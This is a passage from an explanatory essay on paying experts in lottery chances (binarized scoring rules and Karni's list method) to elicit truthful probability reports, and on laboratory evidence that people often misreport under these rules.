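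Each row of the list contains one bet and one stated chance, so the expert has nothing to combine and only needs to choose the option they prefer. Formally, they must never favour a set of choices that is worse in some rows and better in none, a condition known as statewise dominance. Anyone who satisfies the reduction condition also satisfies this one, but the reverse isn't true.

Part of this advantage comes from how Healy defines a belief. He says an expert has belief p if they are indifferent between winning a prize when the event occurs and winning it with a known chance p, which is exactly what the list measures. But suppose an expert dislikes not knowing what their chance of winning will be. They consider success 75 per cent likely, and value a report by averaging the square roots of the two chances it offers, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Under the binarized quadratic rule, this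 expert reports 0.694, just as the analyst with square-root utility did for cash. In the list, they value the bet on success at 0.75 and a known chance k at √k, so they switch at about 0.56. The list has therefore done worse than the scoring rule if the expert's real belief is 0.75, but it is correct on Healy's definition, which puts their belief at 0.56.

Karni's result avoids this difficulty by excluding such experts. As Sandroni and Shmaya explain, he assumes probabilistic sophistication, which means that the expert treats a bet on an event they consider 75 per cent likely exactly like a lottery with a known 75 per cent chance. He also assumes that the expert prefers a higher chance of the larger sum. Sandroni and Shmaya consider these two assumptions sufficient for their own scoring version too, because they take it for granted that a sophisticated expert works out the overall chance.

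Neither version requires the expert to maximise expected utility. Hossain and Okui show that the binarized rule works for anyone who first calculates their overall chance of winning and then prefers a higher chance to a lower one. Someone who treats an 84 per cent chance as though it were 64 per cent still prefers it to an 83 per cent chance, which they also shrink. The order matters because an expert who believes the event has probability 0.8, but gives it a weight of 0.61 when averaging the two chances of winning, will report 0.61, as they would for cash.

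Under the original version of prospect theory, Hossain and Okui also require that losing feel like getting nothing or like a loss. That theory weights the chance of each prize separately, and the two weights can add up to less than 1. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights, an even chance of prizes worth 100 and 90 to the expert has a value of only about 80. The expert would rather have the low prize for certain, so a higher chance of the high prize isn't always an improvement. The principal can avoid this by paying nothing to an expert who loses.

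### Why sure payments can't do the same

Schlag and van der Weele prove that no table of cash payments can make honest reporting optimal for every expert without a lottery. Such a table would have to work for a risk-neutral expert, so it would be a strictly proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, the success and failure payments can be equal at no more than one report, so a risk-averse expert would shade the report for almost every belief. (This argument assumes smooth payments, but their proof doesn't need to.) They explain that the principal sees only one outcome but doesn't know two things, the expert's belief and the expert's utility function.

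According to Liu and Saona, Nicolas Lambert showed in 2011 that payments without randomisation can generally reveal only whether an expert thinks an event is more likely to happen than not. His result applies to broad classes of experts whose attitudes to risk are unknown. It is similar to the result for exponential utility described earlier, but covers many more kinds of preference.

The only question the investor can still ask is whether the expert thinks the project is more likely to succeed or fail. To ask it, the investor offers 100 if the project succeeds or 100 if it fails, and lets the expert choose. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) traces to Ramsey the idea that people, whatever their attitude to risk, should want the better prize to depend on the event they think more probable. If they don't mind which event wins them the prize, they must consider the two equally likely.

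Randomisation helps because it gives the investor more events to use in that comparison. Suppose she has an urn with balls numbered from 1 to 100. In row 70 of Karni's list, the expert in effect chooses between winning the prize if the project succeeds and winning it if she draws a ball numbered 70 or lower. If the expert prefers the project in row 70 and the ball in row 71, their belief lies between 0.70 and 0.71. Together, the answers locate the belief to within a percentage point, whatever the expert's attitude to risk.

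A person's probabilities can also be measured without an urn. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* generalises Ramsey's test to any number of events. If exactly one of ten events will occur, and someone doesn't care which of them carries the prize, they must give each a probability of one tenth.

### The assumptions that remain

The expert has to trust the draw. Suppose they suspect that the investor's lotteries pay out only nine tenths as often as she claims, but trust her to pay a bet on the project. In Karni's list, an expert who believes the project has a 0.72 chance of success then takes the bet until the lottery's stated chance reaches 0.80, so their report is eight percentage points too high. Under the binarized quadratic rule, the same suspicion multiplies the expert's perceived chance of the prize by 0.9 whether the project succeeds or fails, so their best report doesn't change.

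*Identification of misreported beliefs* points out that both methods also assume the high prize is worth the same to the expert whether or not the event occurs. If the extra value of the high prize is v1 if the event occurs and v0 if it doesn't, the reported odds under either method are the believed odds multiplied by v1/v0.

An outside stake can make the prize worth more to the expert after one outcome than after the other, and paying in chances may then distort the report more than paying cash. The analyst with square-root utility who expected a bonus of 100 from a success reported about 0.41 for an even chance under the ordinary quadratic rule. If the investor instead offers a chance of a prize of 100, winning it would raise the analyst's money from 100 to 200 after a success, adding about 4.1 to their utility, and from 0 to 100 after a failure, adding 10. The analyst therefore reports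 about 0.29. Cash distorts the report less because each step away from the truth narrows the gap between the analyst's total money after a success and after a failure, which makes the next step less valuable. The difference in the prize's value between the two outcomes stays the same whatever the analyst reports.

### An expert who fears the high prize

Hossain and Okui consider it "hardly a controversial assumption" that the expert prefers the high prize, because the principal can choose both prizes. They are surely right for ordinary sums, but the expert may prefer the low prize if the high one is large enough to put its owner in danger. The method then rewards the expert for being wrong.

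For such an expert, u(H) - u(L) is negative, so they want the smallest possible chance of the high prize. Under the quadratic version, that chance is

1 - p(1 - p) - (q - p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and the expert minimizes the chance by reporting the number furthest from their belief. That number is 0 if p is above one half and 1 if p is below it. An expert who believes the probability of success is 0.8 has an 84 per cent chance of the unwanted prize if they report truthfully, but only 20 per cent if they report 0.

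An investor who doesn't suspect the problem therefore turns down the projects the expert thinks most promising. Even if she does suspect it, she can infer from a report of 0 only that the expert's belief is at least one half, and can't tell whether it is 0.51 or 0.99.

A prize can exceed the expert's ideal sum without causing this reversal. The endangered expert from the earlier example would most like to have $800,000. When the quadratic rule's top payment was $1 million, this expert reported 0.54 for a belief of 0.9. If the investor instead offers a chance of $1 million or nothing, the expert reports 0.9, because they still prefer $1 million to nothing despite the danger. But if the low prize is $700,000, they prefer it to $1 million and report 0. If the low prize is $600,000, they value the two prizes equally and have no reason to favour any report. The investor should therefore consider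 how the expert ranks the two sums, and a low prize of nothing is the safest choice here as well.

Karni's method fails in the same way if the expert has to state a single number. If this expert's belief is 0.8, reporting 0 gives them a 50 per cent chance of the unwanted prize, the lowest available. But if they can fill in each row of the list separately, their choices reveal both the belief and the fear. In the rows below 80, they choose the stated chance, because it is less likely than the bet on success to pay that prize. In the rows above 80, they choose the bet. An expert who wants the prize switches at the same row, but from the bet to the stated chance.

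## Whether people report truthfully when paid in chances

In theory, the binarized rule makes the truthful report best for anyone who wants the prize and combines the chances correctly. Whether people do report truthfully is hard to check because nobody can see the belief behind a report. Researchers therefore use known probabilities, as in the dice experiment in Ouagadougou. If an urn holds 70 red balls and 30 blue ones, an experimenter can pay someone for reporting the chance of drawing red and see whether they say 0.70.

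Healy and Kagel point out in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat* that the test's easy question may make people suspect a trick, while a harder one leads to mistakes that look like misreports. A subject can also pass the test by copying the number from the screen without thinking about the payment.

### Comparisons with money payments

Hossain and Okui tested their rule on 153 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. The students saw how many of an urn's 100 balls were red, blue and black, and reported the probability of an event such as drawing a red ball. After ten unpaid practice rounds, each student played one round under the binarized rule and one under the ordinary quadratic rule. The binarized rule either added 600 yen to the student's money or took away 200. The quadratic rule added 600 yen minus 800 times the squared error, so a truthful report earned the same on average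 under both rules.

In the 2010 version of their paper, the average squared error was 106 squared percentage points under the binarized rule and 170 under the quadratic rule, equivalent to typical errors of about 10 and 13 percentage points. Most of the improvement came at low probabilities. For a true chance of 10 per cent, the fitted line gives an average report of about 12 per cent under the binarized rule and 17 per cent under the quadratic rule. For a true chance of 90 per cent, it gives 85 and 84 per cent. Students who were more cautious in a separate set of gambles gave flatter reports under the quadratic rule but not under the binarized rule. Expected utility predicts this pattern, but the statistical evidence for it was modest.

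Hossain and Okui also ran an experiment in which the two rules should work equally well. In Hong Kong, 62 students estimated companies' earnings from sets of ten forecasts. The uncertainty was symmetric, so even a risk-averse student's best report under the quadratic rule was the mean. Students were about equally accurate under both rules, which suggests that the binarized rule's advantage in Japan came from removing the effect of risk aversion. In *Replication*, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) repeated the probability experiment with each subject facing only one of the rules, and the binarized rule again did better.

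Glenn Harrison and co-authors tested the principle behind the rule by giving people choices between gambles. When gambles pay in lottery tickets for a single fixed prize, people should choose the one that pays the most tickets on average. In *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, subjects were generally risk averse when the gambles paid money, and paying in tickets moved them significantly towards risk neutrality. Healy and Kagel write that Harrison and co-authors also ran a related study of probability reports, which found that reports under the binarized rule did about as well as quadratic-rule reports corrected for risk aversion, and better than uncorrected ones.

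Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink had found the opposite in 1999. In *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, subjects chose between gambles and valued them, with one group paid in lottery tickets and another in money. The group paid in tickets departed further from risk neutrality. The gap grew when subjects could easily look up each gamble's expected value, although that was the only number they needed to make the best choice.

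Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021), in *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, used two standard tests of attitudes to risk and found that fewer than half of the participants behaved as if they were risk neutral when paid in tickets. This is compatible with Harrison's result, since a method can make people less cautious on average without making most of them risk neutral. Selten and co-authors' result is harder to reconcile with Harrison's. Hossain and Okui's finding that the binarized rule is better than the quadratic rule doesn't show that people report truthfully under it. In their experiment, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that average reports under the binarized rule matched the true probabilities.

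### Two urns and an eight-dollar prize

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people report more truthfully when they know what each report pays. In each of ten rounds, a computer chose a red or a blue urn. Undergraduates in Pittsburgh were shown the chance that it had chosen the red one, which was two, three, five, seven or eight in ten, and used a slider to report that chance. They then saw two balls drawn from the chosen urn and updated their report after each one. The score set their chance of winning $8.

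All the subjects learned that their most accurate guess gave them the best chance of winning. Groups of about 60 differed in what else they learned:

- Full information: the instructions described the rule, and the screen showed the chance of winning with each urn as the subject moved the slider. After each round, subjects saw the chance they had earned.
- Calculator: subjects had full information, plus a tool that combined the two chances into one for any belief they entered.
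- No numbers: subjects learned only that an accurate guess was best.
- Feedback: subjects began with no numbers, but after each round they saw the chance their reports had earned with the urn the computer had chosen.
- Description: subjects read how the computer would decide whether they won, but saw no chances of winning.

The table shows how often the report made before any balls were drawn differed from the stated chance. The last two columns split the misreports in the column before them, leaving out the few that were on the opposite side of 50 per cent from the stated chance.

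| Group | All stated chances | Stated chance of 50% | Other stated chances | Misreports towards 50% | Misreports towards nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback, rounds 1 and 2 | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
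| Feedback, rounds 9 and 10 | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |
| Description | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |

Only 15 per cent of subjects with full information reported the stated chance in every round, compared with 50 per cent of those who saw no numbers. Misreports were off by almost 17 percentage points on average, so most weren't small slips of the slider.

When the stated chance wasn't 50 per cent, subjects who saw no numbers about the payments misreported it about a fifth of the time, and subjects with full information did so more than half the time. Both groups answered the same question with the same slider, so confusion about the question can't explain the difference, and seeing the payments must have caused many of the additional misreports. Some subjects also seem to have known that they weren't giving their best guess. Afterwards, 85 per cent of those who saw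 no numbers about the payments agreed that they had always reported their most accurate guess, compared with 70 per cent of those with full information.

The feedback group's results support this conclusion, because its subjects began as truthfully as those who saw no numbers and misreported more often as they learned about the payments. Most of the additional misreports moved towards the nearer extreme, although Danz and colleagues interpret the increase as the same bias towards the centre developing over time. Subjects may have moved towards the extreme because they saw only the chance they had earned with the urn the computer chose. If the red urn had an 80 per cent chance, they usually saw the result for red, which a higher report would have improved, and only occasionally saw the result for blue, which it would have made worse.

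Danz and colleagues also ran a version that didn't ask about beliefs. They showed 162 people 11 pairs of lottery tickets taken from the binarized rule, each with one red ticket and one blue. A pair might offer a 36 per cent chance of $8 on the red ticket and a 96 per cent chance on the blue. Participants picked a pair, knowing the chance that the red ticket would be the one that counted. When that chance was 20 per cent, 50.6 per cent chose a pair closer to the centre than the best one, and 19.8 per cent chose one closer to the nearer extreme. When it was 30 per cent, the figures were 38.3 and 18.5 per cent. So at most 30 per cent of participants chose the best pair in the first case, and at most 43 per cent in the second. Misunderstanding what a probability report was can't explain these choices, because participants weren't asked for one.

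The pattern also appeared when subjects had to work out the probability from the balls they saw. When the true probability was moderately high or low, 11.6 per cent of the reports from subjects with full information were exactly 50 per cent, four times the rate among subjects who saw no numbers.

### Why seeing the payments makes reports worse

Under the binarized rule, a guess ten percentage points away from the stated chance lowers the chance of winning the prize by only one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents when the prize is $8. Danz and colleagues paid each subject for one guess from each of two rounds out of ten, so each guess had a one in 15 chance of counting. A ten-point miss therefore cost about half a cent on average.

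Weak incentives mean that subjects lose little by misreporting, but they don't explain why subjects misreport. Those who saw no numbers faced the same incentives and mostly reported truthfully. The quadratic rule also gives the same penalty for reporting too high as for reporting too low by the same amount, so weak incentives alone wouldn't move reports towards the centre.

People may fail to combine the chance of each urn correctly with the chance of winning if that urn is the one used. Someone who believes red has an 80 per cent chance and moves their report from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers their chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue. This looks attractive to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely. The temptation is greater near certainty. Moving a report from 0.99 to 0.89 raises the chance of winning with the unlikely urn from 2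 to 21 per cent, and lowers it with the likely one only from 99.99 to 98.79 per cent. In the laboratory data, subjects moved their reports an estimated 29 per cent of the way to 0.5 when the stated chance was 20 or 80 per cent, but only 15 per cent of the way when it was 30 or 70.

People may also understand the calculation and still prefer similar chances of winning under either outcome to a high chance under one and a low chance under the other. They would then be hedging over chances as a risk-averse expert hedges over money. One subject wrote that they had mostly reported 50 per cent because it gave them a 75 per cent chance of the $8 whichever urn the computer had picked. Another thought that reporting 50 per cent gave them their best chance of making the most money, which is a mistake about the odds rather than a preference for safety.

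The calculator made misreports towards the centre about as common as those towards the nearer extreme, which suggests that people who moved towards the centre had often failed to combine the chances. From the rates for stated chances other than 50 per cent, Danz and colleagues roughly attribute 38 per cent of the misreports under full information to the task itself, 25 per cent to failing to combine the chances, and 37 per cent to something else about the incentives. The 25 per cent may be too low, because a calculator helps only those who use it well. Subjects who did better on a short test of careful reasoning misreported less when they had the calculator, but scores didn't predict misreporting among those with full information alone.

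Healy replies that every smooth proper rule creates the tempting trade, not just the binarized rule. When someone with a belief of 0.8 lowers their report slightly from the truth, they must gain four points in the unlikely outcome for each point they lose in the likely one. If they gained less, they would do better to raise their report, and if they gained more, they would do better to lower it. A principal therefore can't remove the temptation by changing the formula, and has to change how people see the trade instead.

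### How the method changed a finding about gender

Researchers often use reported beliefs to explain behaviour, so misreports can lead to mistaken explanations. Danz and colleagues showed this by repeating a 2007 study by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund. The original study found that men chose to compete more often than women who performed equally well, partly because the men were more confident.

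The repetition took place online with students from the University of California, Santa Barbara. They added two-digit numbers, first for 50 cents per correct answer and then in a four-person tournament that paid the winner $2 per answer. They next chose one of these payment schemes for another round of sums. At the end, they reported how likely they were to have come first, second, third or fourth in the tournament, and the binarized rule gave them a chance of winning $4. Only some saw how each report would affect that chance.

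| | No numbers | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women in the analysis | 74 | 68 |
| Gap in reported chance of coming first | 14.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Gap in choosing the tournament | 25.8 points | 35.7 points |
| Gap in choosing it after allowing for confidence | 14.6 points | 38.2 points |

Each gap is how much men exceeded women, after allowing for performance. A researcher who had only the reports from students who saw no numbers would conclude, as Niederle and Vesterlund had, that men were more confident and that this partly explained why they competed more. A researcher who had only the other students' reports would find no clear difference in confidence and conclude that confidence explained none of the gap in competing.

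Misreports towards the centre could produce this result. If a share α of each group reports the same central number whatever they believe, the measured gap in confidence is 1 - α times the true gap. When students saw no numbers, the men's reports were further from the centre, so the men could move further towards it. If the reports understate the difference in confidence, controlling for reported confidence can't remove the full effect of true confidence on the choice to compete.

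However, these samples were small. The gaps in confidence, 14.8 and 3.8 points, differ by 11 points, but the standard errors of the two estimates imply a standard error of about 8 for that difference, so chance could account for it. The repetition shows how the choice of method could reverse a conclusion. The laboratory results make it plausible that this happened, but the repetition doesn't establish how large the effect was.

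### Lists, screens and replications

Karni's list method doesn't require the expert to combine chances. Healy and Kagel report that Holt and Smith found in 2016 that people reported better with a list than when they named a single number under the same rule, but that nobody had compared lists with the binarized rule.

Healy and Kagel made this comparison with students at Ohio State University, who could win $8. One group used lists, another used the binarized rule, and a third saw no numbers. A smaller group was paid in chances under the linear rule, which makes 100 per cent the best report for any event more likely than not. The table shows how many students gave the true probability when answering alone.

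| Question | List | Binarized rule | No numbers | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing red from a jar with 12 red marbles out of 20 | 91.7% | 96.6% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| Fair coin landing heads | 91.5% | 84.8% | 93.7% | 79.7% |

These students reported truthfully much more often than those in Pittsburgh. The list didn't clearly do better than the binarized rule, and hiding the numbers wasn't clearly better than showing them. But truthful answers to an easy question don't show that the payment rule caused them. Under the linear rule, nine in ten students reported truthfully about the jar, even though this gave them a 52 per cent chance of winning and a report of 100 per cent would have given them a 60 per cent chance. They may have wanted to be honest or not noticed that they could improve their chances.

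The students also answered in pairs after discussing the question in a chat window, so Healy and Kagel could look for signs of attempts to manipulate the reports. They found that 5 of 61 pairs using the list either experimented with the payments or departed from a belief they had stated, compared with 18 of 61 using the binarized rule. Only 3 pairs using the list and 8 using the binarized rule departed from a stated belief. Healy's course slides, updated in March 2026, give lower counts, with one such pair under each method. Both sets of slides conclude that deliberate manipulation was rare, although the binarized rule seems to have prompted more experimenting.

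Healy and Kagel suggest that the screens in Pittsburgh may have caused some of the misreports. They asked students to type a number, whereas Danz and colleagues used a slider and showed payments that changed as subjects moved it. Subjects with full information did worse than those who saw no numbers. Both groups used the slider, so its clumsiness can't explain the difference, but the changing payment figures could have distracted people from the stated chance. The choice of questions may also matter. Healy and Kagel's easy questions had answers of 50 and 60 per cent, which leave little or no room to move towards the centre, and Danz and colleagues found most of their effect at 20, 30, 70 and 80 per cent.

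Healy and Kagel then ran an online experiment with about 100 people in each of five groups, and concluded that the Pittsburgh results are sensitive to the screen. They ask readers not to call this a failed replication, because they also changed the subjects, the instructions, the pictures and the scaling of the payments. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards the centre by reanalysing the original data, which increases confidence in Danz and colleagues' calculations but doesn't show whether new subjects would behave the same way.

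In a later online study, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule and a version of Karni's method with simply asking people, with no payment for accuracy. A summary by their research centre, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, reports that the theoretical advantages of the two payment methods didn't always lead to better data.

Healy and Kagel recommend using a list, explaining it in the instructions but not on the decision screen, and telling people that the truth is best for them. A similar approach may also work for the binarized rule, because subjects in Danz and colleagues' description group did nearly as well as those who saw no numbers. But Danz and colleagues are uneasy about relying on incentives that work better when people don't see them, and suggest asking simpler questions instead.

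An investor who only needs to know whether a project has more than a 70 per cent chance of success could let the analyst choose between a prize if the project succeeds and a 70 per cent chance of the same prize. An analyst who believes the project has an 80 per cent chance would lose ten percentage points of their chance of winning by choosing the second option, ten times what they would lose by reporting 70 per cent under the binarized rule. The investor would learn only whether the analyst's belief was above or below 70 per cent.

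### Expected utility as a description of people

When a principal pays cash, a curved utility function can explain why reports lean towards one half. It can't explain this when the principal pays in chances of a single prize, and neither can any weighting of the overall chance of winning, as long as people prefer a higher chance to a lower one. The Pittsburgh misreports are therefore evidence against a much wider class of theories than expected utility.

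Earlier explanations of what people report when paid in cash are also in doubt. Danz and colleagues ran an online version that paid a quadratic score in cash, and again found more misreports when people saw the payments. For stated chances other than 50 per cent, the rate was 39.2 per cent when people saw the payments and 25.6 per cent when they didn't. Subjects' attitudes to risk didn't predict how often they misreported. Hossain and Okui did find a link between caution and flatter reports under the quadratic rule, so curved utility may still be part of the explanation. But some of what researchers have called risk aversion may come from difficulty combining chances, or from a preference for similar results whichever outcome occurs.

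If the students who told the truth under the linear rule cared only about the prize, they departed from the theory in the opposite direction. Expected utility could still explain their reports if they also valued honesty. But a principal could then no longer predict reports from the payments alone, and would need to know how much each person values honesty.

None of these experiments contradicts the mathematics. Expected utility still shows which report is best for someone who wants the prize, and how much any other report costs them. Many people evidently don't work this out when a report that is ten points off costs them about half a cent. An analyst with $100,000 at stake would have more reason to work it out, but experiments with eight-dollar prizes can't show whether the analyst would.
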